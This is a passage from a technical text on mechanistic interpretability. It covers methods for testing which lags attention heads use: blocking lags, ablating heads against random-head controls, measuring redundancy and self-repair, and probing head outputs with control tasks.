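We can test whether a head's useful input comes from short lags by blocking its access to lags 0 to k, then restoring it and blocking all lags beyond k instead, and comparing the damage. If the head is a short-lag monitor, blocking only the short lags should do nearly as much damage as removing the whole head. Repeating the comparison for several values of k shows where the useful range ends. Removing the whole head can't show which lags matter, because it removes every lag at once.

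The usual way to block a position is to set its score to minus infinity before the softmax. The weights must still add up to 1, so the remaining weights grow in proportion. Suppose a head puts 0.70 of its weight on lags 0 to 10, 0.10 on longer lags and 0.20 on an attention sink. If we block the short lags, the remaining weights grow by a factor of 3.3, to 0.33 on the longer lags and 0.67 on the sink. If we block the longer lags instead, the remaining weights grow by a factor of only 1.1. Blocking the short lags therefore removes recent information and also more than triples the distant contribution, and either change could cause any damage we see.

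Redistribution may explain a puzzling result by Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They gave models ten labelled examples of letter sequences and asked whether a new sequence repeated two letters, as in "X H X H". They then mean-ablated the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores. In a separate test, they blocked the same heads only from attending to the positions an induction head would attend to. As a control, they removed random heads from the same layers.

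| Accuracy, in % | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Induction heads removed | 51.5 | 72.5 |
| Induction positions blocked | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| Random heads removed | 79.7 | 84.1 |

In Llama-3-8B, blocking the induction positions caused most of the damage that removing the heads did, which is good evidence that these heads matter because of where they attend. In InternLM2-20B, blocking caused more damage than removal, which Crosbie and Shutova take to mean that the heads depend on their usual attention pattern. Another explanation is that a blocked head's attention weights still sum to one, so it copies content from the wrong positions, whereas a mean-ablated head adds a neutral average output.

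Setting the blocked weights to zero after the softmax and leaving the others unchanged avoids boosting the other positions, but it shrinks the output, including any part that is the same at every step. To keep that shared part, one can leave all the weights unchanged and replace the projected values at the blocked lags with the average projected value. This is probably the cleanest method, because it removes only what distinguished the blocked steps from the average.

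*Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* (2025) keeps the sink available by restricting heads to a local window plus the first few tokens. A sink can then absorb freed weight without adding much to the output, although in the example above the weight on the longer lags would still more than triple. The paper also labels a head "local" or "long-context" separately for each query, based on how much of its weight falls inside the window, so the same head can be safe to restrict at one step and not at the next.

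At the first few steps of an input, the blocked range may cover every visible position, leaving the softmax no positions to weight. One way to avoid this is to block lags only at the step where the model gives its answer, but this misses anything the head contributed at earlier steps. Damage from blocking short lags also doesn't show that the event was recent, because nearby positions can hold older content.

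### Inputs that require a particular lag

Average loss over ordinary text is a poor measure for these tests, because few predictions depend on any one lag. If one token in 500 depends on an event 40 steps back, and removing a head raises the loss on that token by 2 nats, the average rises by only 0.004 nats. Racioppo measured an effect of about this size for the slowest head in the design with a bank of timescales. An average this small could come from a head that matters a lot for a few tokens or slightly for all of them.

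Accuracy on a targeted task is better, but it can miss some effects of removing a head. Huang tested GPT-2 small on an arithmetic task, where its accuracy was 0.0%, and on a copying task, where it was 99.5%. No ablation can lower the first figure, and an ablation lowers the second only if it makes a wrong word the most probable. On the copying task, the average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of 0.44. If removing a head lowers that average by 0.41 nats, the equivalent probability falls to about 0.29. This may still be the highest probability of any word, so accuracy may not show the change.

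A suitable set of inputs makes the answer depend on an event at a known lag:

1. Fill a sequence with neutral steps.
2. Place an event of type X or Y a few steps before the end, say at lag 3, and choose the type at random.
3. Place a second event much further back, say at lag 60, and choose its type independently.
4. End with a question about either the recent event or the distant one.
5. Vary the amount of neutral material before the distant event, so that neither event always has the same absolute position.

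Both tasks then use the same sequences and differ only in the question. The intact model should do about equally well on the two tasks, with room for its accuracy to fall. If it already does poorly on questions about distant events, removing almost any head may reduce its accuracy more on that task than on the other.

### Two heads, two tasks and control heads

The following numbers are invented. Head N puts most of its weight on recent steps and head F on distant ones. Random guessing would score 0.50 on both tasks.

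| | Near-event task | Far-event task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Drop without head N | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Drop without head F | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Average drop without a random head from the same layer | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Drop exceeded by 5% of such random heads | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Neuropsychologists call this crossed pattern a double dissociation. If removing F hurt the far task and removing N hurt neither, F might be a generally important head and the far task the more fragile one. General importance and difficulty can't explain the full table, because each head matters much more for one task, and it is a different task for each head. We can measure this reversal as (0.31 − 0.02) + (0.27 − 0.03) = 0.53 and compare it with the same sum for random pairs of heads.

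The table shows that the model relies on the two heads for different tasks, but it doesn't show what either head does. Head N might, for example, help the model interpret the question about recent events without reading the event itself, and removing it would give the same row. Blocking lags would separate the two explanations, since only a head that reads the event needs lag 3. Even then, N might respond to only one kind of event. The small numbers are also ambiguous, because another head may do the same work or later layers may make up for the loss.

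Removing any head does some damage, so the test needs random heads for comparison. Huang ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads on half of the copying examples, then tested the top five, one at a time, on the other half to guard against heads that ranked highest by luck. The top five had an average effect of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five did as much damage.

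These controls show that the five heads matter, but not that they matter specifically for copying. By Huang's figures, removing them also raised the loss on the arithmetic task by about 0.27 nats, and four of the five were in the first two layers, whose output all later layers depend on. The difference of 0.139 nats between the tasks wasn't clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and in a larger rerun it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The same test did show an effect specific to copying in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. Arithmetic is a weak comparison because the model can't do it. Near-event and far-event tasks are better controls for each other, provided the model can do both.

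*Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) describes the published experiment closest to this design. It ranks heads by the average distance of their attention, sets the outputs of either the long-range or the short-range heads to zero, and has the model fill in masked text whose evidence lies at varying distances. Removing the long-range heads hurt performance much more, and the gap widened as the evidence moved further away. This supports the claim that the model relies on those heads for distant evidence. But the paper reports no distance at which removing the short-range heads hurt more, so the result is half of a double dissociation. The intact model also did worse at longer distances, which may have made it easier to disrupt there.

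The measure used to sort the heads also matters, because a sink can inflate an average distance, as an earlier example showed. *BOSCH* (2026), a paper on choosing which heads to restrict to a short window, describes two alternatives: the share of a head's total weight that falls inside the window, and the distance from the last answer token to the token the head attends to most.

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) found a double dissociation between tasks that don't differ by lag. Their transformer predicts the output of several number generators from the preceding outputs alone. Each generator computes a hidden state from the previous one by multiplying, adding a constant and keeping the remainder. One kind outputs only the high bits of the state, and another, called XSLRR, scrambles the bits first. Tao and Barkeshli removed one head at a time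 by setting all its values to zero, and measured accuracy at the 512th number.

In the last layer, removing head 0 or head 6 substantially lowered accuracy on the high-bits generator but barely affected accuracy on XSLRR. Removing head 3 or head 5 strongly affected accuracy on XSLRR but didn't affect it on the high-bits generator. Tao and Barkeshli conclude that these heads have task-specific roles. The ablations are evidence that the model relies on different heads for the two generators, but they don't show what each head computes or whether the heads read from different lags.

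The same model would suit a lag test. With the settings used here, the lowest bit of the hidden state repeats every 2 steps, the next every 4, and so on. Attention in the first layer peaks at distances of 64, 128 and 256, while later layers attend to shorter distances. If the first-layer heads use these cycles, performance should drop far more when lag 128 is blocked than when lag 120 is, and it should drop most on generators whose output still shows the cycle.

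### Removing induction heads in a recall test

Bajaj and colleagues ran one of the larger head-removal experiments on memory for order. Mistry and colleagues had earlier found that removing induction heads from GPT-2 eliminated its tendency to continue a repeated list in its original order. Bajaj and colleagues extended the test to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

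The prompt is the 500-word list described earlier, with one of its words repeated at the end. Lag +1 is the word that came right after the repeated word in the list. They recorded the probability of each list word as the next token and averaged over 5,000 random orders, so that associations between particular words would cancel out. Both versions of Qwen and Gemma had a clear peak at lag +1, and so did instruction-tuned Mistral. Base Mistral tended to repeat the word itself, and both versions of Llama were nearly flat.

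They then removed heads in order of induction score and, as a control, removed random heads from outside the top 300. The table gives the probability at lag +1. For the instruction-tuned models, the first column gives the value with one random head removed, which is the closest published figure to the intact model's.

| Model | Intact, or nearly so | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
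|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.0093 |
| Mistral, base | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| Qwen, base | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0027 |
| Gemma, base | 0.0713 | 0.0021 | 0.0048 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0017 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.0437 | 0.0142 | 0.0687 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.0054 | 0.0002 | 0.0059 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 0.0050 | 0.0016 | 0.0144 |

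In the five models with a clear peak, removing induction heads lowered the peak by 67% to 97%. The contrast with removing random heads was strong in four of them. The exception was base Gemma, which had the highest peak. Removing 100 random heads from it cut the probability by 93%, nearly as much as removing 100 induction heads. The difference was clearer with only 30 heads removed, when the probability was 0.002 after removing induction heads and 0.022 after removing random ones.

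The random heads also weren't a neutral control. Removing them raised the probability in the other seven models, by a factor of nine in base Llama. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of these heads normally work against continuing the list. They excluded the top 300 heads by induction score, so the control set contained only heads with relatively low scores. Unlike Crosbie and Shutova, they didn't match the random heads to the layers of the induction heads. The results for very large removals need some caution because, for all four base models, the published probability is identical to five decimals with 200 and 300 random heads removed. That would be unlikely if the larger set really removed 100 more heads.

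Removing induction heads from only the top half or only the bottom half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number across the whole model, so the heads responsible seem to be spread through its depth. Bajaj and colleagues also tried what they call mean ablation, replacing the heads' attention scores with their average. The heads then attend evenly to everything, which removes the attention pattern but keeps the values. The peak shrank again, but less than with complete removal, so part of that larger effect may come from losing the heads' average output.

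Llama, Mistral and Gemma also slightly favoured the last words of the list. This recency effect persisted after induction heads were removed, which suggests that other components produce it, such as heads whose scores fall with distance or rise with absolute position. The effect also often grew, which is harder to explain. Some of the probability lost at lag +1 could have moved to recent words, but recency also tended to grow after the removal of random heads, which usually raised the probability at lag +1. Many of the removed heads may also have carried information from further back, so that removing them left the most recent words with less competition. Bajaj and colleagues do not determine the cause. A double dissociation would also require finding heads whose removal reduces recency but leaves the lag +1 peak intact.

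They also tested whether the heads matter for a task the models can perform. The prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters. Each of the first nine was followed by a copy, and the model had to copy the tenth. Mistral and Gemma didn't learn this reliably. After a given letter, instruction-tuned Llama produced the correct next one with probability 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads reduced this to 0.28, and removing 50 random heads reduced it to 0.90. According to an Indiana University summary of the research, removing random heads weakens the effect modestly. That fits the letter-copying result, but in the word-list test, removing random heads usually had the opposite effect.

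The outcome depended heavily on how many heads they removed:

| Model | Heads removed | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | Induction | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Llama, base | Random | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, base | Induction | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Qwen, base | Random | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | Induction | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
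| Qwen, instruction-tuned | Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Removing 50 heads from instruction-tuned Qwen showed a very clear contrast between induction heads and random heads. When 100 were removed, removing random heads did more damage than removing induction heads, presumably because the model no longer worked. A study that tested only one of these counts could therefore reach a misleading conclusion, so studies should vary the number of heads they remove and compare each result with removing the same number of random heads.

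The two tasks also require very different lags. The item to retrieve is 249 steps behind the current one in the word list, but only about 14 steps behind in the letter task. Removing heads from the same ranking hurt both tasks, which supports the view that these heads find whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current item, at any distance. Blocking all lags beyond 100 in these heads could confirm this. If the view is right, the block should remove most of the lag +1 peak in the word-list test and leave letter copying largely intact.

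## Redundant heads and models that compensate for a missing head

If removing a head barely changes the model's answers, the head may do nothing for the task, or the rest of the model may be compensating for its absence. A large drop in performance is ambiguous too, because removing a head can disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to the function the head is named for.

### Heads that look unnecessary one at a time

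In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads in an English-to-French translation model one at a time, starting with the 96 in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Only eight of these 96 removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those eight improved it.

Many heads were unnecessary only as long as others remained, so the other 88 could not all be removed together without harm. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by gradient (here, the loss's response to a small change in a head's strength) and removed the lowest-ranked heads first. They could remove about 20% of all heads in the translation model, and about 40% in BERT, before performance fell noticeably. With only 20% of the encoder's heads left, the translation score fell from 36 to around 30.

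In the same year, Voita and colleagues gave each head a learnable on-off mask and trained the model to rely on fewer heads, as Kadem and Zheng describe it. Most heads could again be removed. Because the model learns the masks during training, the remaining heads can adapt, so there may be fewer of them than the original model used.

Duplicate heads are the simplest explanation for such results. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) shows attention maps from a small model with four heads per layer, in which two heads follow one pattern and two follow another. But heads with the same time profile may copy different things from the same steps, so they aren't necessarily duplicates.

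Suppose two heads both copy an event flag from 40 steps back. Each adds 2 to the running state, and a later layer reports an event if the total exceeds 1. Removing either head leaves a total of 2, so the output doesn't change. Removing both leaves 0, and the model misses every event. Removing one head has no effect only because the later layer has a threshold. If the output were proportional to the total, removing either head would halve it.

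### Backup heads in the indirect-object circuit

Some heads contribute more when another head is missing. In 2022, Wang and colleagues described the best-known case, in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three "name-mover" heads help write the correct name to the output, but removing all three does little damage because eight "backup name movers" compensate.

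Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The intact model scored the correct name 2.57 higher than the other name. Removing the name movers lowered this margin only to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

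To check that the backups were compensating, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups could respond.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in this task to two other heads, which normally lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, these heads have less to suppress, so they lower the score by less.

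### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which process each step separately, also lowered the top word's score less than usual. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Because the experiment removed whole layers, it doesn't show which heads compensated.

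McGrath and colleagues also describe two ways that removing a head can leave the model's output unchanged. In erasure, a later component subtracts whatever the head adds, so the head has no net effect even in the intact model. In self-repair, a later component supplies the head's contribution only when the head is missing. Comparing the later component's output before and after the removal distinguishes the two, because it goes from negative to zero under erasure and from zero to positive under self-repair.

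In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads on ordinary text and compared the change in the correct token's score with the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing the head raised the score.

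Some of this repair involves no other head. Before computing scores, the model divides the final running state by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest shrinks the state, so S falls to S′ and the division enlarges everything that remains. The score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

If the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the loss disappears, although no component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, but they treat this as a rough figure.

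They also remark that models don't seem to self-repair when previous-token and induction heads are removed. If so, a small drop after removing a lag-1 head is less likely to be the result of self-repair. But this evidence is anecdotal. In a model with several lag-1 heads in one layer, like the one Bushnaq and colleagues studied, duplicate heads could also hide a head's importance without any self-repair.

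### Does compensation begin with the removal?

Research from 2026 suggests that much of the compensation for a missing head is already active in the intact model, although the term "backup" implies that a head switches on when another disappears.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the running state in normal runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Removing a head from such a model therefore probably also removes some of the later subtraction, which makes the effect of the removal look smaller. GPT-2 doesn't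 show this pattern, so its backup name movers need another explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether compensation switches on. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied these neurons' values with a parameter λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at λ = −1 they have the values from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 they are halfway between. At each setting, they measured the contribution of later components to the correct verdict.

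A component that switches on would give a flat line followed by a rise. Most components gave a nearly straight line instead:

contribution = b + γλ

For example, with b = 0.1 and γ = −0.3, a component contributes −0.2 in the intact model and +0.1 at λ = 0. A researcher who saw this gain of 0.3 in an ablation study might call the component a backup, but the component responds to the signal in the same way throughout. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could be applied to followed a line, all with negative slopes.

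Gong and colleagues' results also fit a gradual response, since the backups contributed more as more name movers were removed. But three of the ten heads didn't follow the line, and most of Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, so truly dormant backups may still exist. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can have the same activity, gradient and single-removal effect in the intact model as an irrelevant head.

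How much normalisation matters also seems to depend on the experiment. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

### When a removal breaks the model

McGrath and colleagues found that removing early layers had large effects on the output, but these came through later components, as the early layers contributed almost nothing to the output directly. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce, and later layers may then behave erratically.

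Suppose removing a "long-lag monitor" lowers the correct answer's score by 3, but by only 0.2 when we freeze all later layers at their outputs from the intact run. Most of the damage then comes from changes in the later layers. They may have lost information about the event, as an induction head does when its previous-token head is missing, or the removal may have disrupted them in general. Counterfactual ablation can distinguish these cases because it removes the event information but otherwise keeps the head's output normal. If the damage remains, the later layers probably needed that information.

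### Why training leaves spare heads

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of redundancy. In its single-location model, one token in each sequence carries a signal whose direction varies between sequences, and the other tokens contain only noise. An attention layer has to output the token with the signal by taking the unweighted average of its heads' outputs.

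In the first phase of training, all heads learn the average direction of the signal, so they do the same job. They specialise later, once small random differences between them have grown, learning the strongest variations in the signal first. For a signal with D dimensions, the number of examples needed is proportional to D for the first phase and to D log D for specialisation.

Michel and colleagues saw a compatible pattern in a small translation model. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads seemed about equally important. From the tenth epoch, they could remove up to 40% of heads and keep 85–90% of the score. But the early heads could have been equally important while doing different jobs.

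In the theory, standard softmax can't switch off a spare head because each head's weights must add up to 1. Suppose a layer has two heads and the sequence has ten tokens. One head puts all its weight on the right token, while the other doesn't match this sequence's signal and spreads its weight evenly. Averaging them gives the right token a weight of 0.55 and each other token 0.05, so the second head adds noise. Permanently scaling down the second head doesn't solve this, because it may match the next sequence's signal. Sagitova and colleagues found that versions of softmax that can switch heads off for a given input had lower errors, especially when the signal was strong and could point in any direction.

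The theory explains why heads begin as duplicates and why spare heads stay active, but it doesn't predict how many a large language model will have. It covers a single layer, without the output projections and later layers that could filter out noise. Heads in real models can also put unneeded weight on an attention sink. In related theories of in-context regression, redundant heads do almost no harm. This theory also places the signal at a random position, so the heads specialise by content, and it doesn't address whether heads would divide up lags.

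### Removing heads singly and together

To test two heads for redundancy, we remove each one alone and then both, and compute

interaction = damage(A and B) − damage(A) − damage(B)

If removing either head A or head B alone lowers accuracy by 0.02 and removing both lowers it by 0.30, the interaction is 0.30 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.26. Nearly all of the damage appears only when both heads are missing, so the role belongs to the pair rather than to either head. Equivalently, removing B lowers accuracy by 0.02 when A is present and by 0.28 when A is missing, an increase of 0.26.

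| Relation between the heads | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Each head does a separate part | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B works only with A's output | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

The sign of the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is easy to misread. If two heads can replace each other, removing both should do more damage than the sum, as in the first row of the table. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), labels head pairs "strongly redundant" when the joint effect is smaller than the sum. For one pair, the joint effect on the output was 0.004 and the sum was 0.019. At least one of these heads must have had an effect of about 0.01 or more alone, and removing the other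 as well undid more than half of it. Two heads that push the output in opposite directions would produce this result.

The interaction also depends on how we measure damage. Suppose the correct answer scores 3 points above the next-best answer, and two heads with unrelated jobs each add 2 points to that margin. Removing either head leaves a margin of 1, so the answer is still correct. Removing both leaves a margin of −1, so the answer is wrong. The interaction is therefore positive when we measure accuracy, but 0 when we measure the margin, which falls by 2 for each head alone and by 4 for both. We should compute the interaction on the margin as well as on accuracy. The duplicate heads in the threshold example would still interact on the margin, because their threshold is inside the model.

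Detecting a small interaction between heads A and B requires precise measurements, because the interaction combines scores from four runs: intact, without A, without B and without both. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.01, the interaction has a standard error of 0.02. Measuring random pairs of heads from the same layers shows how large an interaction to expect between unrelated heads.

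### Too many groups to test

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10^43 groups of all sizes. Testing every pair can still miss redundancy, because if any one of three heads is enough to perform a task, the model can still perform it after two are removed.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this search by choosing a set of heads to remove and measuring every other head's importance before and after. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of heads. In the indirect-object circuit, their method ranked a random backup head above a random non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. But the researcher has to choose the right set first. When Gong's team removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The ranking agreed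 with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering several mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Greedy search removes heads one at a time, each time choosing the one that seems least important. If the ranking is fixed at the start, both heads in a duplicate pair may rank near the bottom and be removed early. Ranking the heads again after each removal helps, because the remaining duplicate becomes more important once the other is gone. But a tiny difference may decide which duplicate remains, so the result does not show that only that head can do the job.

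Removing random groups of heads can miss a redundant pair or make its effect hard to isolate. In layers with eight heads, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), on how language models recover from corrupted inputs, removes three random groups of four heads and three of six. A particular pair has only about a 50% chance of falling within at least one of the groups of four. For the groups of six the chance is about 90%, but four other heads are also missing, so we can't attribute the damage to the pair. Because the design tests one layer at a time, it would also miss redundancy between layers, such as the redundancy between the name movers and their backups.

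### Long-lag jobs that belong to several heads

Several heads may share the job of "long-lag monitor", each covering some kinds of event or part of the range of lags, or any one of them may be able to do the whole job alone. We can distinguish these possibilities by removing heads and testing the model on questions about distant events. If the heads divide the work, removing each one should hurt performance on some questions, and the interaction between removals should be near zero. If any one head is enough, removing a single head should have little effect, and the interaction should be large. The second result would support the claim "the model needs head A or head B to detect events 60 steps back", but not "head A is the long-lag monitor".

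Time profiles alone aren't enough to find all the heads in such a group. *Copy Suppression* found that the name movers influence where the compensating heads attend, so a compensating head's attention pattern can change when the name movers are removed. A head that looks short-lag in the intact model might then attend to distant steps. Short-lag heads in successive layers can also relay information about a distant event.

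After removing a suspected long-lag head, we should measure the other heads' time profiles and contributions again, on both near-event and far-event questions. Heads that become more important only for far events may belong to the same long-lag group. Removing the whole group should bring far-event accuracy close to chance and leave near-event accuracy mostly intact. If both fall, the result doesn't support the claim that the group specializes in long lags.

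## Probing a head's output for recent and distant events

In the earlier two-head example, removing head N couldn't show whether the head brings in the recent event or only helps the model interpret the question. A probe on N's output helps distinguish these cases, because it can recover the event only if the output carries the event or something correlated with it.

### Accuracy against lag

The procedure has four steps:

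1. Freeze the model and run it on many sequences that contain events at random places.
2. At a chosen step, record the head's own numbers (64 in GPT-2 small), before the output matrix.
3. For each lag k, train a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to report whether an event occurred k steps earlier.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new sequences and plot it against k.

As in the ablation tests, the events should occur in half the cases at each lag, so that a constant answer scores only 50%.

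The curve for one head means little without comparisons. In this invented example, all the probes read from the same step of the same sequences:

| What the probe reads | Event at lag 3 | Event at lag 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer's input | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Head N | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Head F | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| All heads in the layer | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| All heads, random labels | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Probing the layer's input shows whether earlier layers may already have brought the event to the current step. If the input alone gave 0.90 at lag 60, F could reach 0.88 by copying the current step. A probe on the input and F's output together would then show whether F adds anything. The joint probe on the heads finds information spread across them. Its lead over F at lag 60 suggests that other heads also carry something about the distant event. A probe trained on random labels should score at chance, and a higher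 score usually means that test data leaked into training.

Lag in this curve is how long ago the event occurred, which can differ from how far back the head attends. The earlier head looks one step back but copies content imported from 31 steps back, so the probe's accuracy would peak at lag 31.

The closest published experiment probes the whole running state rather than single heads. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe predicted the current token, the next one, or a token one to three steps back. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers, which didn't happen at other kinds of token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens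 with a representation of the whole name. A low score at lag 1 therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost the information, and averaging over all tokens would hide the difference between the last tokens of names and other tokens.

Some heads carry the time since an event, and a probe for "steps since the last event" would suit them better than a probe for one fixed lag. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), on how a language model tracks the length of a line of text, sketches a simple example. The head starts with all its weight on the last line break and moves a share α to each new token. The line break adds nothing to the output, while every other token adds a vector proportional to its length in characters. With α = 0.05, ten tokens of four characters give an output of 0.05 × 40 = 2, and the output grows as more tokens follow the line break.

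### When the recent past reveals the distant past

Suppose the data are temperature readings with a correlation of 0.99 from one step to the next. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor at every step, readings 100 steps apart still correlate at 0.99^100 = 0.37. A probe can then guess old readings from a head that copies only the current one. For normally distributed readings, the best guess about whether the reading k steps back was above the median is right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.99^k)/π:

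| Lag k | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

This head has no memory, although the curve looks like a slowly fading memory. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows the same problem more generally. When a representation lacked a feature but contained a correlated one, a probe for the missing feature still scored above 50%, and its accuracy rose with the correlation.

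A quick check is to run the probe on future steps. A head with a causal mask can't attend to later steps, yet in the temperature example the probe would also score 0.86 for the reading ten steps ahead. A model trained to predict a series may store its predictions, so future accuracy is an inexact baseline. *Future Lens* (2023), for instance, uses linear models to predict later tokens from a single hidden state.

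Inserting events drawn independently at each lag, as in the near-event and far-event tasks, removes the problem. The event must also leave no trace in later readings. If a spike raises the temperature for the next 80 steps, a head can detect it 60 steps later from recent readings alone. A completely artificial event may make the head behave differently than it would on normal data, so the event's shape and size should be realistic.

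In language, random tokens serve the same purpose. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) tested heads on repeated sequences of random tokens by taking the dot product of each head's output with the vector of the token that an induction head should copy. This test needs no trained probe.

Probes trained on ordinary data can fail on test data that lacks the same correlations. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) trained probes to read a noun's gender and number from three language models. When the test set also included sentences with the gender or number changed, accuracy fell in every setting. It fell especially sharply for probes that read a vector for the whole sentence instead of the noun's own vector.

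### Probes that work out the answer themselves

A powerful probe can compute an answer that the head never computed. Suppose a head's output contains one flag for an event at lag 3 and another for an event at lag 60. A linear probe can't reliably detect whether exactly one event occurred, because no threshold on a weighted sum of the two flags separates those cases from the rest. A probe with a hidden layer can easily detect this by combining the flags itself, even if the head's output contains only the separate flags.

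In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this task only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

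| Probe | Real task, in % | Control task, in % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the control task, so its small gain on the real task probably reflects the probe's own capacity. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because the first layer's vectors make each word's identity easier to read.

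Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need controls but criticise this control task in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere. The control can therefore be easier than the real task, and its best solution is pure memorisation.

For a lag probe, the more likely shortcut is position. If distant events occur more often late in a sequence, the probe can do well by reading only the current position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls that would suit this case. One gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so only the position still helps predict the label. A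 lag probe should perform clearly better than probes trained on either control.

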